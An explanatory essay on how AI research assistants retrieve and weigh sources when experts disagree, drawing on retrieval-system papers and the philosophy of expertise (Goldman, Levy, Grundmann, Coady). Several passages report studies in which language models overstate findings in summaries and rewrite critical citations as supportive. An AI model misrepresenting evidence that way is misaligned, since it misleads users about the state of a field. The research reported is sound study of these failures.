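# Can AI research assistants judge expertise in unsettled scientific fields?

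## What an AI research assistant has to decide when experts disagree

An AI research assistant is a system that answers questions by finding, reading and summarising scientific literature. This task is called literature synthesis, and it means combining many sources into one account of what researchers in a field know and what they dispute. The assistant consists of a language model, which is a program that learned to continue text from a very large body of text, and a search tool whose results are passed to the model. A deep research agent is an assistant that plans its own searches, reads many pages and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one.

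When sources agree, an AI research assistant can mostly synthesize them by copying carefully, but when they disagree, it has to give some more weight than others, even if nobody designed a rule for this. It may weight them by number, as when a report opens with "most studies find", or by reputation, as when a report leads with the view of a famous laboratory. Readers rarely see how the assistant weighted the sources.

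### From question to report

In answering any question, a model draws on what it retained from its training texts, and it usually retains claims best when many texts repeat them. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide for life scientists, warn that models do well where training text is plentiful and become unreliable at the frontier of knowledge. Their example is a doctoral student trying to learn a subtle concept that appeared earlier the same year. Models are also poor at recalling where a claim came from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had six models supply references from memory for gaps in 1,746 conference papers on language processing. Depending on the model, 39.5% to 81.9% of these references had a match in a bibliographic database, compared with 86.7% of the references the human authors had used.

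An AI research assistant also gets information through retrieval. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce a deep research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes its report from the question and the pages it has gathered. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such tools, current products differ in speed and citation style but are converging on this loop.

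Fetching a page adds its text to the prompt but does not change the model. The software puts the text next to the user's question, and the model processes both before it writes. The prompt has to fit the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Romanov and Niederer add that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

The commercial products publish little about their inner steps, so an open system makes a better specimen. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe one that answers questions from 45 million open-access papers; Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), from the institute that helped build it, announced the journal's acceptance of the work. The system cuts each paper into blocks of 250 words. When a question arrives, one model pulls out the 100 blocks closest to it in meaning. A keyword search in Semantic Scholar, a database of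 papers, adds the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and a web search of academic sites adds ten more results. A second model then reads every candidate passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The system mixes citation counts into that score, keeps at most three passages from any one paper, and hands the top passages to the model that writes. That model drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again if the criticism names a gap, and finally checks that its claims carry citations. Before the redrafting begins, the whole arrangement fits in one line:

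y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D the store of papers, R the retriever, G the writing model, y the answer and C its citations. G can cite only what R retrieves.

Larger systems divide the work among several models. In 2025 Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that plans the research and subagents that search in parallel and send back condensed findings. A separate citation agent then attaches sources to the report's claims. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes reader agents that extract information, an aggregator that turns the extracts into a "mini-report" for each task, and a writer that combines the mini-reports. The model that writes the final text may therefore be working from summaries of extracts rather than from the papers themselves.

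### Where a source gains or loses weight

The assistant first searches for sources, and the effect of this step is the hardest to see. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Adding rules about source quality to the prompts helped. Commercial search engines also rank pages partly by authority and freshness, according to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Research*, a survey of AI research systems. The assistant gives no weight to a paper that the search doesn't return, and the user has no way to notice. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls this the "bias of ignorance".

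The evidence is mixed on which papers gain citations from the use of language models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined model-generated references that turned out to be real. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the median reference had over 1,000 citations, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100. Yet *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers who adopt language models cite more books and more recent, less-cited work than before. The two findings are compatible if models favour famous papers mainly when citing from memory, and search corrects some of that bias. But the second finding concerns human authors, who still choose from what the tool offers them, so it may not apply to an agent that chooses for itself.

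Selection narrows hundreds of results to the few dozen passages that fit in the prompt. Shi and colleagues review many selection methods, and nearly all of them rank documents by relevance to the question, not reliability. A page that confidently restates the question's terms will tend to score well, while a critique that rejects them may not.

The way an AI research assistant summarises a source can change how much weight the source carries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated results more broadly than the originals did in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the ten models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries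 as in human-written ones. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the rates may have changed. But an assistant that turns a finding about one group of patients into a finding about patients in general still gives that finding more weight than the evidence supports.

The assistant then has to combine what it has read, and Shi and colleagues list three strategies for handling conflicting sources. A system can score each source for credibility, ranking a leading journal above an unverified blog. It can have several agents debate the evidence. Or its developers can train it with a reward for statements that the retrieved evidence strongly and consistently supports. This reward works well unless the evidence is consistent because it all comes from one origin.

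It is harder to say how often agents make mistakes when they combine sources. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 100 runs from each of two agents, counting cases in which the agent overlooked a contradiction or relied too heavily on sources that appeared early or prominently. They found 10 such cases for Open Deep Research running on GPT-5 and 23 for Step Deep Research running on Step-3.5-Flash. Unsupported claims were more common, with 25 and 80 cases respectively. But the tasks came from a general benchmark. An agent can overlook a contradiction only if there is one, so the rate could well be higher on questions that specialists actively dispute.

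Finally, an assistant's wording can change how much weight a paper gets. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, saw the text around a missing citation sentence and wrote a replacement. Another model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the six models. When the human sentence was critical, the model's replacement was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. Shifts from criticism towards support were far more common than the reverse. The models had not read the cited papers for the task, so an assistant with the papers in its prompt might do better.

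### Settled, unsettled and fringe

A field is unsettled when its competent specialists still disagree on the answer, and often on how to find it. Quantum mechanics is an example. In 2025 *Nature* asked more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists, what the theory says about reality. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the commonly taught view that a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Another 17% preferred views in which the theory describes only what observers know, and 15% chose "many worlds", in which every possible outcome happens in a separate branch. Only 24% thought the interpretation they favoured was correct. The researchers also disagreed on method, with 58% expecting experiments to help settle the question.

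High-temperature superconductivity is a messier case. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes four decades of work on copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. The experimental results conflict when interpreted through existing theories, and each theory explains at best some of them. This, rather than a failure to reproduce experiments, is the main difficulty. Even so, some of the 67 questions that specialists wrote for the study have widely agreed answers. Similarly, physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality all do the same calculations. The term "unsettled" therefore applies first to questions, and to a field only when enough of its central questions are open.

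On a settled question, competent specialists agree, whatever the public thinks. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) used the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19 as their survey's baseline for consensus. They collected 6,807 responses from scientists in 12 countries. Human-caused climate change is another standard example. The Journalist's Resource quotes a paper reporting more than 99% agreement on it in the peer-reviewed literature.

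In a fringe dispute, someone contests the answer to a settled question, but competent specialists are not divided. Vickers and colleagues point out that people sometimes believe experts are split when they are not. An assistant that gives both camps equal space in a fringe dispute misreports the field as badly as one that presents the leading view of an unsettled field as established.

An assistant can't tell an unsettled question from a settled one with fringe dissent before it starts weighing the experts' views. The difference depends on whether the dissenters are competent specialists, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

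### Expertise, authority and frequency

A claim can be backed by expertise, authority or frequency, and these are easy to confuse. Expertise is the ability to reach true answers in a field, whether or not others recognise it. Authority is recognised standing, shown by things like positions, prizes, journal publications and citation counts. Frequency is how often a claim appears in the texts a model learned from or has retrieved.

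In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain, more than the vast majority of people, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions there. A "reputational expert" is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. A novice is anyone, human or machine, who cannot settle a question in the field by their own competence. When two authorities conflict, the novice therefore faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-experts problem.

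An AI assistant that can read a thousand papers in an afternoon can still be a novice about what Goldman calls primary questions, the ones a field exists to answer, such as why these copper compounds superconduct. Secondary questions concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An assistant could answer the secondary questions about superconductivity better than most physicists, listing every theory with its defenders and objections, and still be unable to tell which theory is right. Whether a model is a novice depends on the question, so one that can prove a theorem for itself is not a novice about that theorem.

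The quantum survey shows how much the three can differ. Frequency favours Copenhagen, since more respondents chose it than any other interpretation. Authority doesn't settle the question, because leading physicists disagree. Anton Zeilinger and Alain Aspect shared a Nobel prize in 2022 for quantum experiments, but when Zeilinger said at the theory's centenary meeting that there is no quantum world, Aspect disagreed. Among respondents who had done research on the foundations of the theory, the people closest to the question, only 20% chose Copenhagen. We can't tell from these results who has expertise in Goldman's sense, because nobody yet knows which interpretation is true. Closeness to the question may be a good sign of expertise, or foundations research may attract people who dislike the textbook view.

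AI research assistants are often advised to weigh claims by the authority of their sources, not by how often the claims appear. This advice is sound when authority reflects expertise. Anthropic's agents improved when their prompts steered them away from content farms, because academic PDFs are usually written by people who know more than content farm writers do. In an unsettled field, authority is a weaker sign of expertise, because recognised authorities disagree and at least some of them must be wrong.

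The usual measure of authority is the citation count, which rewards claims that many authors have repeated and favours older work. Liu and colleagues found that when human authors cite a paper to contrast with it, they tend to pick recent papers with relatively few citations. At least in language processing, then, a filter that favours highly cited papers ranks the papers involved in current disagreements lower.

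### Twelve documents

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant whether a certain mechanism explains a certain effect, and the assistant finds twelve documents. Nine support the mechanism, but all nine restate or build on the result of one early paper, and none reports a new test. Two are failed replications by teams independent of each other and of the early paper's team. The last is a critique by a specialist, who argues that the original experiment could not have distinguished this mechanism from a rival one.

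Counting sources favors the mechanism, nine to three. Weighing them by authority probably favors it too, because the early paper has had years to collect citations, including some from those nine. But tracing each claim to its origin leaves one positive result for the mechanism, and two negative results and an objection against it.

The pipeline does little to reveal that picture. OpenScholar's limit of three passages per paper stops a single long article from filling the prompt, but nine papers that repeat one result could still contribute 27 passages against nine from the dissenters. The multi-agent design in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* tags each piece of evidence with an identifier made from its source page's address, so nine pages get nine identifiers even if they all trace back to the same result. If an aggregator then condenses the evidence to "most studies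 support the mechanism", the writer has no way to recover how many of those studies are independent.

Counting independent sources does not settle the matter either. The failed replications may have been careless, or the early experiment unusually good. The specialist may be the only person who understands the problem, or may be defending a rival theory. The assistant still has to state how confident it is in its report. It must decide how much the nine agreeing documents add to the one they came from, and how much the two failed replications and the critique should lower its confidence.

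## How an outsider can tell which expert to trust

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman gave this question its modern form in the novice/2-experts problem. When two apparent experts contradict each other, can a novice have a good reason to trust one more than the other?

Scientists can assess each other more easily than a novice can assess them. A physicist can compare a colleague's claims with her own beliefs, then rely on colleagues who pass that test to assess people further from her own work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this calibration. A novice can't do it without beliefs about the subject to compare the claims with. Some philosophers hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is a reason not to, but this principle doesn't help when two people contradict each other, because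 it supports both equally.

Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might play the same role for experts: the arguments they offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including credentials), interests and biases, and track record. The novice only needs to be justified in giving one expert more credence than the other, not to believe either outright.

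Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices lack the expertise needed to use any of the five kinds of evidence well. Whether this is true depends on what a person needs in order to use each kind.

### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" for a novice who can't establish whether it is true, and "exoteric" for one who can. The novice may not know the vocabulary, or may understand the statement but be unable to check it. Many of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice also has trouble judging how strongly they support the conclusion. A novice who can judge both the premises and the support has what Goldman calls direct justification for believing the conclusion.

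A novice can gain indirect justification for trusting one expert over another by watching how they argue. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a reply. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but superior knowledge would explain the pattern, and whoever knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a witness can be coached to give them.

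A language model can judge arguments directly better than most novices can, because it can interpret the vocabulary of nearly every field and check some arguments, such as a proof or a statistical calculation. But it can't tell whether someone contaminated a sample any better than a person who was not in the laboratory.

Indirect justification is harder to get from text because the model has to verify that the retrieved papers include the whole exchange. If they contain an objection and no reply, the criticized author may have had no answer, but may also have answered at a conference, thought the objection too weak to answer, or replied in a paper the search missed. The model also has to distinguish a real rebuttal from a paragraph that only looks like one.

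In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann describes a German dispute in which a debating performance misled people. In late 2018 the German Society for Pneumology, relying on a meta-analysis of 400 papers, argued that nitrogen oxides harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler replied, with 113 co-signers, that this defied common sense, since smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and don't die within months. He then debated an epidemiologist on television. Köhler was quick and trenchant, while the epidemiologist awkwardly cited numbers and studies, and the audience came away confused. Yet the epidemiologist did research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides and had the support of the overwhelming majority of specialists, whereas Köhler ran a hospital and had never worked on the question.

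Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. Written argument has the same weakness, which is getting worse because anyone can now have a language model write a fluent reply to any objection. In an unsettled field, both camps have been answering each other for years, so each can reply to the other's objections without faking anything.

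### Agreement

Goldman argues that if nearly all other experts side with one of the two, their agreement gives the novice a reason to do the same only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word.

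People can meet this condition by running their own experiment, or by looking hard for faults in someone else's reasons and finding none. That complicates the case of the twelve documents, nine of which restate or build on one early result. Even without new data, the agreement among those nine is worth something if the researchers examined the original experiment critically before relying on it, but nothing if they accepted the claim unexamined. Papers rarely record which happened.

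A novice who relies on agreement among experts needs to know who the experts are and how they reached their opinions. Grundmann points out that the first requirement is circular. Agreement is a good sign only among experts, so the novice has to identify the experts before counting them. The second requirement is hard to meet because scientists normally rely on one another. Levy gives the example of a biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and dismisses whole lines of research because others in the field have abandoned them. How much of this reliance is healthy varies by subfield, and only someone who knows the subfield can tell when it has become herding.

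A model can trace the citations, shared authors and shared datasets in hundreds of papers better than a human novice can. It can't trace influence that left no citation, such as a supervisor's opinion or a funding panel's preferences. People who reject a consensus can exploit that gap. Levy notes that climate contrarians regularly attribute the agreement among climate scientists to groupthink, and a novice can't easily show that they are wrong.

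In unsettled fields, the camps are often closer in size. Goldman thinks a novice will then often have no good reason to follow the larger camp, since the smaller one may be more reliable and its members more independent of each other.

### Appraisals and credentials

Credentials are the easiest of the five for an assistant to find, since one search will often turn up an author's degree, post, prizes and publications. Levy cites a ranking by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that places a doctorate above a master's degree, active research above a doctorate, and major grants and awards above ordinary research. A program could apply this ranking without understanding the science.

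It is less clear what a credential shows. Goldman treats it as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that those authorities consider fundamental. If the authorities are wrong about these, the people they certify will probably be wrong too. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions, which found plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise. *Expertise Explained* (2025) makes the related point that patients trust the white coat and the stethoscope because they have no time to test the surgeon. It treats these as signs of expertise that an unskilled person can have and a skilled person can lack.

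Genuine credentials can also mislead. Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to groups that Levy says knowingly promoted false accounts of the evidence. Levy calls them "merchants of doubt", following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. These groups also set up institutions and prizes that resemble mainstream ones. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. His reputation came from earlier work and was weak evidence for his later claim.

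A credential also has to be relevant, and judging relevance takes some knowledge of the field. William Happer, a physicist, denies that humans are changing the climate. Levy points out that climate science depends on physicists, so knowing that Happer is a physicist isn't enough to tell whether he is an outsider to the field.

Publication and citation are also imperfect signs of expertise. According to Grundmann, reviewers accept papers they consider important and well argued, even if they disagree with the conclusions, and controversial papers and surveys are cited especially often. An assistant that ranks authors by standing can probably screen out many people who have never worked in a field, but in an unsettled field it will find professors and prizewinners on both sides.

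### Interests and biases

If a novice knows only that one expert has a reason to mislead and another doesn't, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the second. Interests can distort even sincere judgement. As evidence, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. This gap doesn't prove distortion by itself, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but it is large enough that readers should want to know who funded a study.

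An assistant can often find out about an expert's competing interests, because many papers declare them along with their funding. These statements are reliable only if the authors are candid. It is harder to judge how much a given interest matters. Levy mentions that the tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The findings could be accurate and still draw attention away from cigarettes. It takes knowledge of the science and its politics to see why this money was corrupting when a government grant usually isn't.

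Each side also accuses the other of bias. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige, and many do. A common reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that gathering strong evidence against such a broad theory would take years of work and the help of many laboratories, which a scientist out of favour would struggle to get. Levy accepts the consensus, but argues that a novice who seriously doubts it can't settle the matter by comparing incentives.

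A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect. Goldman suggests that a research community might habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders to attract money. Everyone the novice could consult, including the people who appraise experts, would then have the same bias. A record free of bias and dishonesty is also weak evidence of expertise, since, as Grundmann says, people with no expertise can be honest and impartial.

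### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts could judge when it was made (an "esoteric" statement) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Few people in the year 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same goes for repairs and cures, where there are so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation for success.

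A novice who has verified the track records of a few experts can reasonably think that the people those experts train are also competent, and that those experts' opinions of other experts are worth having. In Goldman's account, a tested track record can therefore support relying on credentials and agreement among experts.

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* extends this idea from people to whole fields. A field is "obvious" if it produces results that an outsider can judge. Planes rarely crash, so an outsider has reason to trust aeronautical engineering, including its licences and peer review. A field is "subtle" if only insiders can tell good work from bad. Particle physics is subtle, but outsiders have indirect evidence for it because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one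 a "cognitive island", where only someone who already has expertise can identify the experts. Morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

Track records also have limits in fields that do make predictions. Grundmann notes that many results stay inside laboratories, and that laypeople often couldn't interpret them anyway. Levy adds that experts can disagree about past events as well as future ones. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations. But other evidence indicates that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on how many people died, a novice can't tell which economists and epidemiologists made accurate forecasts.

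To build an expert's track record from text, an assistant would have to find old predictions, date them, and compare them with later results. It could do this for far more authors than a human reader could. But researchers often phrase their predictions too loosely to score, and an unsettled question usually has no agreed result to compare them with. The assistant can still score the same people on related questions that the field has settled, though those scores are only informative if success on the settled questions carries over to the unsettled one.

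### Who counts as an expert

All five kinds of evidence are supposed to indicate expertise, but philosophers disagree about what expertise is. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, defines an expert in a domain as someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems in that domain that they couldn't solve alone. In Goldman's preferred version, experts can do this because they have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people, and a substantial number of true beliefs in total.

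In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce argues that someone can have many true beliefs about a subject, and use them to help others, without being an expert. In Croce's example, Denny is a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, whose brother has to take a physiology exam of 100 questions drawn from a published list of 10,000. Denny memorises the whole list with its answers and helps the brother score 95%. Denny now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but doesn't understand any of it and couldn't answer a question that wasn't on the list.

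Croce concludes that experts are people who can advance their field. They need a better understanding of it than most people have, along with traits such as curiosity, thoroughness and perseverance. They don't need to be good at explaining, so a chemist who makes discoveries but can hardly talk to anyone is still an expert. A grandmother isn't an expert just because she can correctly tell a child how fish breathe.

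Grundmann rejects both accounts and instead requires an expert to have more evidence about the domain than most people, reason better from that evidence, and be competent enough as a result for others to rely on. Someone can teach well without being an expert, and an expert may teach very badly. Mathematicians have helped biology advance without being experts in biology, and a wine expert may never advance any science. Grundmann also thinks expertise does not require understanding, because the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions without being able to prove them.

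An assistant would choose different experts under each of these definitions. If experts are people who can help laypeople, it should look for those who write textbooks, review articles and clinical guidelines, which are also the easiest to summarise. If experts are people who advance the field, it should prefer researchers with new results, including some whose papers are badly written and rarely cited. Under Grundmann's definition, it should look for people who have handled the relevant evidence and reason well about it, even if they have discovered nothing. In the case of the twelve documents, the specialist who wrote the critique could meet that definition without having run an experiment.

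When a question is unsettled, an expert's ability to help laypeople is the least useful guide to whether to trust them. A review article can explain every theory clearly and still be no more reliable than the field as a whole about which one is true. An assistant needs such articles to learn what the competing theories are, but to judge between them it needs the people who know why the experiments came out as they did.

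### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy agrees that the five kinds of evidence separate better experts from worse ones, and that people use them. Levy and Goldman disagree about whether a novice who is unsure whom to trust can use them to find out. Levy draws on the idea of "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field judges a question in another by assessing the evidence personally. For example, an expert on how viruses evolve usually lacks the competence to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Such judgements are unreliable even though the trespasser is highly trained. Novices also have to judge matters in someone else's field when they decide whether a consensus is independent, a rebuttal works or a grant has corrupted an expert, and they are unlikely to do this better than trespassing experts do.

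According to Levy, people in practice use such evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the people they employ. Climate sceptics do the same with different institutions, and they check credentials and funding about as carefully as everyone else. They end up with false beliefs because they started by trusting the wrong sources. More diligent checking would not help them, so Levy would rather change the environment, for instance by making reliable news sources reach more people than unreliable ones.

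Part of this argument is too strong. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse by looking up, without judging the astronomy behind it, and Nguyen's obvious fields show that some tests are open to everyone. Levy answers that disputes with easy tests don't last, so if a track record could settle a question, people would already have used it. This is plausible for climate change, which thousands of people have argued about for decades, but less so for an obscure dispute in which nobody has compiled the predictions or traced the citations. Sometimes the evidence goes unused because collecting it is tedious, and an AI research assistant makes it easy to collect.

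Goldman also sets a lower standard than the one Levy argues novices can't meet. A novice who can't say which side is right may still have reason to lean slightly one way, for example after learning that every favourable study had the same sponsor. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about.

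Even so, Levy is closer to the truth about unsettled fields. Specialists in these fields are divided by definition, and they often disagree about what would count as a test. Grundmann advises laypeople to start by trusting science as an institution, unless they discover that it is breaking its own rules, and then to follow the large majority of scientists. This would have worked for viewers of the nitrogen oxide debate, who could have found the majority view with a quick online search. In an unsettled field, the advice only helps a novice identify the people worth listening to, because there is no large majority to follow.

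A further reason to doubt the hopeful view is that Goldman's novices are always competent and unbiased, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) observe in *Non experts*. Citing a review of the evidence by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they note that real people do check past performance, majority opinion and incentives, much as Goldman recommends, but also check whether a message fits what they already believe. Nguyen describes how, on a cognitive island, this can lead someone with mistaken beliefs to pick advisers who share the mistakes and become more convinced, without having been lazy or dishonest. A model's starting beliefs come from its training texts, so if it judges experts partly by how plausible they sound, it could favour those who repeat what the texts said most often.

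### Is a well-read model still a novice?

Goldman's 2001 paper allows a weak sense of "expert" that covers anyone who knows a lot about a field's secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence, even if they are largely wrong about its primary questions. A model that has learned most of a field's literature plausibly qualifies. In his 2016 paper, Goldman suggests that Google is an expert, or at least a "meta-expert" that can direct people to authoritative sources.

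Weak expertise is useful here because Goldman's five kinds of evidence draw on facts about the state of a field, such as who has replied to whom, who agrees, who paid for a study and who predicted what. A well-read model can gather these facts much faster than a lay novice, and probably more completely than many specialists would bother to. Levy's objection applies to the next step, interpreting those facts. Someone can know that forty papers cite a result without knowing whether their authors had good reason to rely on it. Specialists decide this partly from knowledge that isn't in print, as the sociologist Harry Collins has argued about the way physicists dismiss fringe papers.

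Grundmann offers a useful test case for the stronger kind of expertise. Max knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and answers any question at once. Max can produce true answers to almost any mathematical question but is still not an expert, because all the answers come from testimony and Max can't reason from mathematical evidence. An assistant that only finds and repeats what papers say is in Max's position or a worse one, since its sources contradict each other and it has no one as reliable as Andrew to ask.

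But unlike Max, current models can re-run an analysis, check a derivation, or detect that two theories predict the same result. A model that does this competently is reasoning from evidence and is no longer a novice on that point. It is hard to establish whether a model is competent enough overall to meet Grundmann's third condition in an unsettled field, because there are no agreed answers to check its answers against.

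A model may be a novice about the main question but not about some of the smaller questions on which the answer depends. That makes it more like a trespassing expert, someone who judges questions outside their own field, than a layperson. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this isn't enough to justify them. They also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously.

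An assistant could apply this to the critique among the twelve documents, in which the specialist argues that the original experiment could not have distinguished the favoured mechanism from a rival one. It can examine that claim without judging the specialist's standing, by working out what each mechanism predicts for the experiment as the paper describes it. If the predictions are the same, the early result gives no reason to prefer the favoured mechanism to its rival, and neither do the nine papers that rest on it. If the predictions differ only under an assumption about how the equipment behaves, the assistant is again a novice, and it should name the assumption in its report and say which specialists accept it.

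## How much weight agreement and past accuracy deserve

When a second expert agrees with the first, or a tenth paper repeats the other nine, an assistant has to decide how much to raise its confidence. Probability theory gives an exact rule for this, but the numbers the rule requires are hard to find.

### What a second opinion adds

The odds on a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a novice multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. When expert X endorses H, the calculation is:

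odds after X = prior odds × P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)

When Y then endorses H as well, the novice multiplies again, but now has to take X's opinion as given:

odds after both = odds after X × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)

Y's agreement adds only the last fraction, which compares how likely Y was to agree with X if X is right with how likely Y was to agree if X is wrong.

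Suppose a claim starts at even odds and X, who is right 80% of the time, endorses it. The odds rise to 4 to 1. If Y works separately, is also right 80% of the time, and agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 4, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y was certain to agree either way, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Y could also start from X's answer and check it, catching half of X's mistakes and never spoiling a correct answer. Y then agrees with probability 1 if X is right and 0.5 if X is wrong, so Y's agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

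Goldman derives the result that Y's agreement with X adds nothing when Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. He calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time still adds nothing if the rate is 40% in both cases. This is true even if Y is reliable. The followers of Goldman's guru are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs. Goldman uses this point against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives positive weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. In that model, every extra follower pulls the novice further towards the guru.

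The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often get their views from the same third person. His caution seems right for published science, since nearly everyone in a field has read the same early papers.

### Coady's reply

In 2006 the philosopher David Coady replied that the principle behind this argument, that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, is not always true. According to Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *DESACORDO E DEFERÊNCIA A ESPECIALISTAS*, Coady objects that Goldman tacitly assumes the novice's estimate of X stays fixed when Y's opinion arrives. But a novice is usually unsure how good X is, and if Y follows X because Y knows X's record, Y's choice is evidence about X. Coady gives the example of a weather forecaster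 whom sensible people trust. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, which Coady calls meta-expertise.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), and that rain is as likely as not. When the forecaster predicts rain, the novice's confidence in rain should rise to 70%. Then a neighbour repeats the forecast without looking at the sky. If the neighbour follows 80% of good forecasters and 20% of poor ones, the novice's confidence should rise to 82%. A second neighbour with the same skill, who judged the forecaster separately, should raise it to 88%. More neighbours like these can't raise it above 90%, because their agreement is only evidence that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time.

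Goldman's formula covers this case unchanged. A forecaster who is right today is more likely to be a good one, and good forecasters attract more followers, so the neighbour is more likely to agree when the forecast is correct. Coady is therefore right that a copier's agreement can be evidence, though Goldman is right that it adds none when the person would have copied the forecaster regardless. The formula also implies that followers' agreement, as evidence that the forecaster is good, can't make the forecast more certain than it would be if we already knew the forecaster was good.

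In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett similarly argues that an agreeing opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after judging that she is good at logic. An observer who doesn't know Chad's assessment learns from the copying that it was favourable, and should trust Beth's answer more. An observer who already knows it learns nothing from the copying, and would find Beth's answer just as credible if Chad had been ill and missed the exam.

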